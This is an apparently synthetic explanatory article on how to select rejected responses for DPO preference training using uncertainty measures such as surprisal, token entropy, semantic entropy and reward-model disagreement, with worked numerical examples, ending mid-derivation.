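# Choosing rejected responses by their uncertainty in preference learning

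## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the entropy of a model's predictions

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that usually follows pre-training on large amounts of text and fine-tuning on example answers. In this stage, the model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one labeled "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

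Developers often sample several responses to the same prompt, which gives them more than one candidate for the rejected response. They can choose one at random, choose the worst, or choose by the model's uncertainty, meaning either how little probability the model gives to a candidate or how widely it spreads its probability over the alternatives. There is no standard method. Researchers have proposed several rules, some of which contradict each other. One is to reject errors to which the model gives a high probability, another is to reject responses the model is unsure of, and a third is to reject responses that are unlikely or plainly worse. There is also an argument that the choice hardly matters. The answer depends on how the training loss treats a rejected response and on what "uncertain" means, so both need exact definitions.

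### Where preference pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older arrangement, in which a fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The other answer becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to choose it separately.

Automatic graders changed this because they can score as many responses as a developer samples. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. A developer samples n responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model, a network that outputs a number for the quality of a response. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Five samples per prompt are common. Xiao and colleagues went up to 200 in their main experiments and 400 in one, though each pair uses only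 two of them.

A general-purpose language model can also grade the responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes this procedure in unusual detail. The developers sampled four responses per prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the top response with the bottom one only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. When several candidates shared the bottom score, they chose up to two of them at random. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of the two models.

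For tasks with a right answer, a checker can replace the score. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface, samples five responses per input and sorts them by whether the final verdict matches an audited label. It keeps at most two responses with wrong verdicts, taking them in the order they were generated without ranking them by difficulty. Because only the verdict is checked, a response with the right verdict can still contain a bad explanation.

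There are surplus candidates mostly because drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is good enough to be the chosen response and at least one is worse. If every sample is equally good, there is no pair to make. *BEACON* (2025) describes a setup that draws 16 samples per prompt and discards the prompt when all 16 get the same reward, and *Q-Reflector* ended up with 559 pairs from 880 inputs. Drawing more samples also leaves many responses that could have been the rejected one.

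One option is to use every possible pair, as Rafailov and colleagues did in an experiment on film reviews. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and made all six pairs from each set. But it is also common to select only the best or worst of several samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) lists this among the usual techniques, and describes whether chosen and rejected responses contribute equally to training as an underexplored question.

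### From comparisons to a loss

Most of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two quality scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r$ for the score:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

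Before 2023 the standard practice was to fit a reward model to the comparisons with this formula, and then to use reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly on it. A penalty, with strength $\beta$, kept the language model close to its starting point. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model, and the argument is short. The penalised problem has a known best solution: the ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Write $q^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the ideal model has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives the reward in terms of the model:

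$$r(x,y) = \beta \log q^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training (the "policy"), and let $q_\theta(y)$ be the same ratio as before with $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal model. The loss for one pair is then

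$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log q_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after fine-tuning, and DPO measures every change in probability against it. *LSC-DPO* (2026) writes the same loss more compactly as $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The margin $m$ is the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, minus the reference policy's gap between the same two responses. It measures how far training has moved the model in favour of the chosen response. Papers also use "margin" for the gap between two reward-model scores, which is a different quantity, so a pair can have a large reward gap and still start training at $m = 0$.

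### What one training step does to a pair

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each training step. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket holds a push up on the chosen response and a push down on the rejected one. In front of it stands a weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which applies to both pushes alike. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair at $m = 20$, which the model already orders correctly by a wide margin, has a weight of about 0.012. A pair at $m = -20$, where training has so far gone the wrong way, has a weight of about 0.088. (The appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses inside $\sigma$. The paper's main text has them in the right order, and so does the derivation by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human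 Feedback*, a textbook on these methods.)

The weight matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

At the start of training, however, the weight is the same for every rejected response. In the LLM-jp-4 recipe, as in most, the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference policy. The two models therefore assign the same probability to any given response, so $m = 0$ for every pair, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, and the weight is $\beta/2$. That is 0.05 at the default $\beta = 0.1$ of Rafailov and colleagues and 0.25 at the $\beta = 0.5$ of LLM-jp-4. At the first step, a candidate rejected response with a log-probability of −200 gets the same weight as one with a log-probability of −20, even though it is far less likely.

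Giving each pair its own $\beta$ changes this only in part. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have other language models set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.3 according to how clear the difference within a pair is. They split the weight into a scale, $\beta$, and a saturation factor, $\sigma(-\beta m)$. The saturation factor still equals one half for every pair at the first step. The scale differs between pairs by up to a factor of ten, but the other models set it in advance, without using the trained model's own uncertainty.

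So if the choice of rejected response matters early on, the difference must come from the gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert describes this kind of gradient as the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely. DPO steps in the opposite direction for the rejected response, and the size and direction of that step depend on the response. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) differentiate the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability and find a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

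That factor needs careful interpretation because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than its probabilities. The parameters produce a raw score (a logit) for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This derivative is 0.999 for a token at 0.001 and 0.9 for a token at 0.1, but only 0.05 for a token at 0.95. The first two tokens therefore get a similar initial push on their own logits, while the token the model was nearly sure to write gets a much weaker one. Where the lost probability then goes depends on the rest of the distribution.

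### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

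$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Standard DPO uses this sum. *Q-Reflector* specifies that it includes every token of the response, from the first through the end marker, and no tokens from the prompt or padding.

Surprisal is the negative log-probability, $-\log \pi$, of a token or a response, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Dividing the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens $T$ gives the length-normalised log-probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

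Token entropy belongs to a position. It is the average surprisal over all the tokens $v$ that the model could write there, weighted by their probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. It does not depend on which token actually appears in the text.

An example prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the response has three tokens, "It's", "Sydney" and the end marker. The example uses invented numbers, a vocabulary reduced to three options per position, and natural logarithms.

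| Position | Token written | Probability | Surprisal | Other options | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's | 0.50 | 0.693 | two at 0.25 each | 1.040 |
| 2 | Sydney | 0.05 | 2.996 | Canberra 0.90, Melbourne 0.05 | 0.394 |
| 3 | end marker | 0.98 | 0.020 | two at 0.01 each | 0.112 |

The response has a probability of 0.0245 and a sequence log-probability of −3.71, or −1.24 per token, which gives a perplexity of 3.44. The mean token entropy is only 0.52. At the second position, the model was fairly confident in its prediction (low entropy), but the response contained a token to which the model gave a low probability (high surprisal).

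If "Canberra" replaces "Sydney" and the third row stays the same, the perplexity drops to 1.31 but the mean entropy does not change. A rule that ranks candidates by entropy would therefore give the right and wrong answers the same score, while a rule based on perplexity would give them very different scores. If the model instead puts 0.90 on Sydney and 0.05 on Canberra, the entropy is again 0.394, but the wrong answer now has the perplexity of 1.31. Low entropy shows that the model has concentrated its probability, but not whether it has concentrated it on the correct answer.

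A response's sequence log-probability depends on its length as well as on how surprising its tokens are. A response of 300 tokens with a mean surprisal of 0.5 has a sequence log-probability of −150, while one of 30 tokens with a mean surprisal of 1.5 has −45. The long response is far less likely as a whole, even though its perplexity is lower. Researchers who pick "unlikely" rejected responses may therefore be picking long ones, unless they normalise for length or, like the LLM-jp-4 developers, remove pairs with very unequal lengths.

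When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the token's expected surprisal is the entropy, by definition. The same holds for whole responses if the terms are summed along each response, but dividing by length makes it inexact because sampled responses differ in length. Developers often break this equality by sampling at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Xiao and colleagues and *Q-Reflector* both used 0.8. At that temperature, the second position in the table would yield Canberra about 95% of the time, and the average surprisal under the original distribution would be 0.25 instead of 0.39. Surprisal can therefore overstate a model's confidence even when it is measured on the model's own samples.

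### On-policy and off-policy candidates

The gap can be much wider when the text doesn't come from the model being trained. A candidate is on-policy if that model produced it, and off-policy if it comes from another model, a human writer or an earlier dataset.

DPO can train on responses sampled from the reference policy or on an existing dataset. Rafailov and colleagues start from sampled responses, but they note that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets. If the model that wrote a dataset is not available, they advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference policy, to narrow the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that wrote the data.

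Projects have since differed on whether to include responses from the model being trained. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 and the datasets around its release in November 2024 showed that at least some responses should come from that model, mixed into a larger pool from other models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, used only responses from other models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen responses, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the rejected ones. The reasoning is that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than which models wrote them.

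On-policy data also becomes outdated as the model trains. The LLM-jp-4 developers sampled their candidates once, from the fine-tuned model, and then trained on the pairs for two passes, so after the first update the responses came from a slightly older version of the model. Iterative methods such as *BEACON* sample new responses between rounds, and online versions of DPO sample them during training.

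When a rule selects responses by uncertainty, the source of the candidates changes what the score measures. If the model itself generated all of them at one temperature, a high perplexity marks a response that the model was unlikely to produce. When the candidates come from several sources, a correct and fluent answer can have a high perplexity only because another model phrased it, and the rule may sort the candidates by source.

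## How a rejected response is picked by its uncertainty

Picking the rejected response by uncertainty changes only one part of the usual pipeline. The sampling, the grading and the DPO loss can all stay as they are. For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Sample N responses. The number ranges from a handful to the 32 used by Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *M3PO*, a method for models that answer questions about images.
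2. Separate the acceptable responses from the unacceptable ones with a checker, a judge or a reward model.
3. Take the chosen response from the acceptable group.
4. Compute an uncertainty score for every unacceptable response.
5. Pick one of them: the highest score, the lowest, one from a middle band, or a random draw weighted by the score.
6. Pair it with the chosen response and train.

Grading has to come before scoring because an uncertainty score does not measure correctness. A developer who applied a "most confident" rule to the whole pool would often label a correct response as rejected. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes a clean split between correct and incorrect responses for questions with known answers. It drops every question that the model gets wrong in all eight attempts, and each remaining question has at least one correct and one incorrect response.

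Published methods use these steps to pick very different responses. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) forms every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution and keeps the pairs with the largest gap in confidence, which favours wrong answers with low confidence. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) scores eight candidates by their log-likelihood per token under the reference policy and can then favour either the most likely or the least likely ones. *AMPO* (2025) picks several rejected responses per prompt, balancing each response's probability under the model, its reward and its difference in meaning from the others. *Q-Reflector* and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* use no uncertainty score.

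### Scores for a single response

An uncertainty score can describe a response, a prompt or a pair of responses. A prompt's score is the same for every candidate response, so it can help decide which prompts to train on but not which response to reject. A pair's score can rank candidates only if the developer fixes the chosen response first, which in effect makes it a score for the other response.

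The simplest response score is the mean surprisal, the length-normalised log-probability with its sign reversed:

$$\bar{s}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Surprisal takes almost no extra compute for the model's own samples, because the sampler has already computed the token probabilities. A response from another source needs one extra pass through the model. The main weakness of surprisal is that it reflects how a response is phrased as well as what it means, a problem that *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes for token-level uncertainty in general. A wrong answer in ordinary words can score as more confident than the same wrong answer in unusual words.

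Dividing by $T$ stops the score from growing automatically with length. Gao and colleagues do not divide, so their log-probabilities tend to be higher for short responses. But according to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dividing assumes that the expected uncertainty of a response does not depend on its length. They consider this approximately valid for some tasks but not for others. For example, when the reference answers to questions are usually short, a long answer may really be more uncertain.

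The mean token entropy uses the spread of the prediction at each position, $H_t$, instead of the surprisal of the token that appears there:

$$\bar{H}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

This score requires the same pass through the model, but the developer needs the whole distribution at every position, not just one probability. The token written at a position affects the score only by changing the distributions at later positions. Length doesn't automatically change the mean, although a long response with many routine tokens will usually have a low one.

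A reader cannot tell from the word "confidence" alone which of these measures a study used. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence at a position as the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens. This is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other $k-1$ then have very low probabilities. Like entropy, it does not depend on which token the response contains.

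Where responses end in a short final answer, a developer can count how many of the $k$ samples agree. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, use

$$C(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{ans}(y_m) = \text{ans}(y)\big]$$

where $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$. They choose a response with the most common answer and reject one with the least common answer, without first checking which is correct. The score needs no probabilities and does not depend on length or phrasing. It does need several samples, and it can take only $k$ different values, so ties are common. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), which also builds pairs from such votes, gives zero weight to pairs in which both answers have the same number of votes.

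Agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore have a human check some pairs with high agreement, as well as the pairs whose chosen answer has the least agreement. They use $C$ to rank the responses to each prompt, then rank the prompts by the chosen response's value of $C$. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* similarly uses a vote threshold to filter pairs. Raising the threshold from 10% to 70% of the votes increased the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected responses from 18% to 68%, but left fewer pairs to train on.

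### Semantic entropy and other scores for a prompt

Counting final answers doesn't work for free text, in which the same answer can appear in many wordings. Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy for this case. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. With $p(c \mid x)$ for the total probability of all the answers in group $c$, the formula is

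$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If a model asked for the capital of France gives probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", the ordinary entropy and the semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" have the same meaning and together have 90% of the probability.

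To form the groups, Kuhn and colleagues use a smaller model that classifies whether one sentence logically implies another. Two answers go together if each implies the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-labelled examples, this matched human judgement 92.7% of the time for one question-answering dataset and 95.5% for another. Ten samples could require up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions, but the classifier is small enough that generating the answers costs more. Several variants are cheaper or less strict:

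- *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups responses by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), which removes the need for the classifier.
- Discrete semantic entropy, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group, so it works even when a developer cannot see the model's probabilities.
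- Kernel language entropy keeps degrees of similarity. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), this lets it recognise answers that are related but not equivalent, which strict groups cannot do.

Researchers also disagree about how to estimate semantic entropy from samples. Kuhn and colleagues average $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups found, weighting each group equally. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects that this is correct only if the groups themselves are drawn according to their probabilities. In the Paris example with groups of 0.9 and 0.1, the equal-weight average is 1.20, but two groups can have an entropy of at most 0.69, so the objection looks right. Researchers who report semantic entropy should state which estimator they used.

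Long responses have lower total probabilities, so they count for less within the groups unless the developer normalises for length. They also rarely imply each other in every detail, so each may end up in its own group. When this happens with ten essays, the discrete version gives $\log 10$, or 2.30, whatever the prompt.

Semantic entropy is a single number for a prompt, so it cannot be used to choose between two wrong answers to that prompt. They can be compared by the share of samples that have the same meaning as each answer. This share is the same as $C(y)$, except that it compares meanings instead of final answers.

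The predictive entropy of the prompt has the same limitation. It is the average surprisal of whole responses, which Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, estimate from $N$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y^{n} \mid x)$$

The score sums the log-probabilities over the tokens without normalizing for length, so a rule that looks for uncertain prompts may instead find prompts that call for long answers. Computing the score only requires drawing samples, but it also counts different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty.

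Muldrew and colleagues use predictive entropy for active preference learning, which means choosing what to send for labelling. They combine it with a pair score, $|\beta \log q_\theta(y_1) - \beta \log q_\theta(y_2)|$, which is the gap between the two rewards that DPO implies. This gap is zero for every pair before training starts, so it cannot rank pairs in the first round.

### Uncertainty about the reward

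All of these scores come from one language model's probabilities, which *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) identifies as a general weakness. A distribution can be concentrated on one answer because the evidence supports it, or because fine-tuning happened to settle on one of several answers that fitted the data equally well. Comparing several models can distinguish these cases, but averaging their predictions first would hide the difference, because five models that each prefer a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability across those answers.

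Most work that follows this approach in preference learning compares reward models. A developer trains $K$ of them and measures how much their scores for the same response differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the usual formulas, the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\bar{r}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y), \qquad u(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(y) - \bar{r}(y)\big)^2}$$

The disagreement $u(y)$ is defined for a single response, so it can rank candidates. It also gives a confidence interval for the reward, from $\bar{r}(y) - c\,u(y)$ to $\bar{r}(y) + c\,u(y)$, where the developer sets $c$. The intervals of two responses bound the Bradley-Terry probability that the first beats the second. The upper bound is $\sigma$ of the top of the first interval minus the bottom of the second, and the lower bound is $\sigma$ of the bottom of the first minus the top of the second. The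 distance between the bounds is an uncertainty score for the pair. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also defines uncertainty for a prompt and two responses together.

Training $K$ complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* lists alternatives that take less, such as training $K$ small networks on top of one frozen language model, or switching off random parts of a single network and repeating the prediction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) uses small networks on a shared frozen model to score responses from 30 language models. Its judge then compares only two responses per prompt, whereas finding the best and worst would require grading all 30.

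The score measures the reward models' uncertainty about a response's quality, not the uncertainty of the model being trained. That model may give a response a very high probability even when the reward models disagree about its quality. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports such disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data and applied to identical responses. How well the disagreement predicts mistakes is less certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles, dropout and interval methods generally beat a baseline with no uncertainty estimate, but not consistently across datasets and measures. Length does not automatically affect the score because the formulas contain no sum over tokens, but if the reward models handle long answers badly, their errors will carry over into the score.

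### One candidate pool under every rule

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A pool has eight responses to one prompt. Four are correct, and one of them, A, is the chosen response, with a mean reward of 2.0, a reward disagreement of 0.3 and a total log-probability of −30. The four wrong answers are:

| Answer | Tokens | Mean surprisal | Mean token entropy | Total log-probability | Agreement | Mean reward | Reward disagreement |
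|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −24 | 2/8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 20 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −18 | 2/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 40 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −100 | 1/8 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| E | 100 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −150 | 1/8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The rules pick these rejected responses:

| Rule | Pick |
|---|---|
| Most confident: lowest mean surprisal or lowest mean entropy | B |
| Most uncertain: highest mean entropy | D |
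| Least likely per token: highest mean surprisal | D |
| Least likely as a whole: lowest total log-probability | E |
| Most likely as a whole: highest total log-probability | C |
| Least agreement | D or E |
| Most agreement | B or C |
| Highest reward disagreement | C |
| Lowest mean reward | D |
| Semantic entropy or predictive entropy | none |

The most confident answer is B, the most uncertain is D, and the least likely is E if likelihood is measured over the whole response. Measured per token, the least likely answer is D, which is also the most uncertain. Length alone accounts for this difference, and it changes the most likely answer from B per token to C over the whole response. The pool's discrete semantic entropy is 1.21 whichever answer the developer rejects.

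A middle band contains C and E whether the responses are ranked by mean surprisal or mean entropy. For a weighted draw, a developer could make each response's probability proportional to $e^{-\bar{s}(y)}$, which gives B a 53% chance, C 27%, E 15% and D 5%. In one of their methods, Melikidze and colleagues instead draw a random reward for each response from its estimated reward distribution, then take the responses with the highest and lowest draws. A response with an uncertain reward is sometimes picked this way even if its average reward is neither high nor low.

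Reward disagreement ranks the responses differently when each is considered alone than when each is paired with A. E has twice the disagreement of B, but with $c = 1$, the probability that A beats B lies between 0.62 and 0.82, while the probability that A beats E lies between 0.86 and 0.96. The interval for E is narrower because E's reward is much further below A's, and the logistic function is flatter at larger reward gaps. C is the most uncertain in both rankings, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.94.

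Gao and colleagues combine quality and probability. They reject the response $y$ with the highest value of

$$S(y) = \big(g(y_w) - g(y)\big) - \alpha \max\big(0,\ \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \delta\big)$$

where $g$ is a quality score from a separate model, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are settings. With the mean rewards as $g$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10$, B scores 1.0, C 1.5, D 1.0 and E −3.0, so the rule rejects C. Gao and colleagues describe the last term as a possible bonus for responses that the model generates confidently. But the maximum can never be negative, so all a confident response can do is avoid a penalty. B and C both avoid it, and C wins because its quality is lower. The rule removes improbable candidates and then takes the worst of the rest, which is not the same as rejecting the most confident error.

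E is the answer most likely to mislead an entropy rule, which would treat it as a confident error even though the trained model would almost never write it. Its mean entropy is 0.4, nearly as low as B's, but its mean surprisal is 1.5. At most positions, the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens, and the response often contained others. A gap of 1.1 per token over 100 tokens would be very unusual in a response the model sampled itself at a temperature of 1. E therefore probably came from another model or a human writer, and the developer should not count its answer as a vote when measuring agreement. The developer can detect the problem by subtracting entropy from surprisal, which gives −0.1 for B, −0.3 for C, 0.5 for D and 1.1 for E.

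### What an average over the response hides

Even for the model's own samples, the mean surprisal can hide an error. Suppose a 200-token solution has one wrong digit with a surprisal of 5, while every other token has a surprisal of 0.1. The digit raises the mean only from 0.10 to 0.12, so a correct solution in slightly less common words, with a mean of 0.15, would look more uncertain. The same digit would raise the mean to 0.35 in a 20-token response, so errors are harder to detect from the mean in long responses.

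The tokens after the error make this worse. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including the mistake, so the steps that follow from a wrong digit can have low surprisal and low entropy. A long, consistent continuation brings the average back down.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* (2026). They were selecting training data for a reward model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, not picking rejected responses. From 17,000 preference pairs, they kept the 2,500 with the lowest entropy. When they measured entropy only at the verdict token, the model reached 77.15% on a benchmark. When they averaged entropy over the whole text, it reached 69.37%, slightly below the 69.77% from a random selection. They suggest that averaging over a long text dilutes the signal.

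Other scores use only part of a response. Fu and colleagues average their token confidence within overlapping windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and then use the lowest window, the lowest 10% of windows, or the last part of the response. *GEM* (2025) combines the entropy of the final answer with the average entropy of the highest-entropy tokens in the reasoning, and favours responses that are uncertain during the reasoning but confident in the final answer.

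The evidence for these local scores is mixed. Fu and colleagues used their local score to weight votes among 512 answers. On one mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.9% with average confidence and 83.9% when they kept only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence near the end. Keeping 90% gave 69.9% again, and their main comparison does not apply the 10% filter to average confidence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the local score and how much from the strict filter. For a larger model on the same competition, the strict filter lowered the result from 92.9% to 88.9%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the "lowest 10%" score depends strongly on window length.

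Searching for the least confident passage also relies on errors occurring where confidence is low. *ThinkRouter* (2026) found that in models that do some of their reasoning without writing it in words, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer had, in most cases, fewer low-confidence steps than reasoning that ended in a right one. If that also holds for ordinary text, a wrong response may have no low-confidence passage to find.

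Which wrong answers count as confident depends on the confidence estimator. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured confidence in wrong answers with several estimators and found that they assigned different ranges of values. It sorted the wrong answers into bands separately for each estimator, labelling the middle 50% "high confidence" and the top 25% "very high". A developer who used that definition to choose "high-confidence errors" as rejected responses would take them from the middle of the ranking.

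## The case for rejecting the model's confident errors

A wrong answer does harm in proportion to how often the model gives it. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 40% of the time when users ask for the capital of Australia, and "Melbourne" 1% of the time. Training that eliminates "Melbourne" can raise accuracy on this question by at most one percentage point, while eliminating "Sydney" can raise it by up to forty. A developer who can train on only a few preference pairs should therefore use "Sydney" as the rejected response.

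This argument assumes that the probability lost by the rejected response goes to a correct answer, and that training does not cause likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response also falls. The argument is hard to dispute if both assumptions hold. Most researchers who make it use the term "hard negatives", which comes from an older branch of machine learning.

### Hard negatives in contrastive learning

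Contrastive learning trains a network to turn inputs such as images or sentences into vectors, so that related inputs get similar vectors. Each example has an anchor, a positive that belongs with the anchor, and some negatives that don't. Write $s^+$ for the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and $s_j$ for the similarity between the anchor and negative $j$. A common loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

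The derivative of this loss with respect to $s_j$ is $e^{s_j}$ divided by the whole denominator, so a negative's influence grows exponentially with its similarity to the anchor. If the positive has a similarity of 5 and two negatives have 4 and −2, the derivatives for the negatives are 0.27 and 0.0007. The network learns almost nothing from the distant negative because it already separates that negative from the anchor.

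*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) strengthens this effect through sampling. A negative's chance of selection grows exponentially with its similarity to the anchor, and a parameter controls how steeply.

A contrastive loss weights each negative by its current similarity, so hard negatives get more weight from the first step. DPO starts every pair at the same weight, however likely the rejected response is, so a developer who wants hard negatives to count for more early in training has to select them. Because of this difference, good results with hard negatives in image or text retrieval don't guarantee good results in DPO.

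### Three meanings of "hard"

In preference learning, researchers use "hard" for at least three properties of a rejected response:

- High reward: a reward model or judge scores it almost as highly as the chosen response.
- High likelihood: the model in training gives it a high probability, so the model is liable to produce it.
- Similarity: its wording or meaning is close to that of the chosen response.

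A rejected response can be hard by one measure and easy by another. Suppose the prompt asks for Australia's capital, the chosen response is "It's Canberra", and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.90. "It's Sydney" is then hard by likelihood and by similarity, because the model is likely to write it and it differs from the chosen response by one word. But it is easy by reward, because an accurate reward model would give it a low score. Conversely, a polished answer with one small factual mistake, written by a larger model, may score nearly as well as the chosen response even though the model in training would almost never write it.

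Only likelihood measures the model's confidence. Evidence that high-reward or similar responses work well therefore supports the case for confident errors only indirectly.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *HPS* that contrastive learning usually selects negatives by similarity between vectors. They use closeness in reward instead because they consider it impractical to get good vectors for generated responses. That may be too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) compare the steps of two solutions using sentence vectors from a small off-the-shelf network.

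### Drawing rejected responses from the model itself

There is also a mathematical argument for likelihood. It starts with chosen responses alone and derives what the rejected ones should be. Suppose a developer wants a distribution that gives the chosen responses a high probability, and builds it from the reference policy and a reward $r_\theta$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

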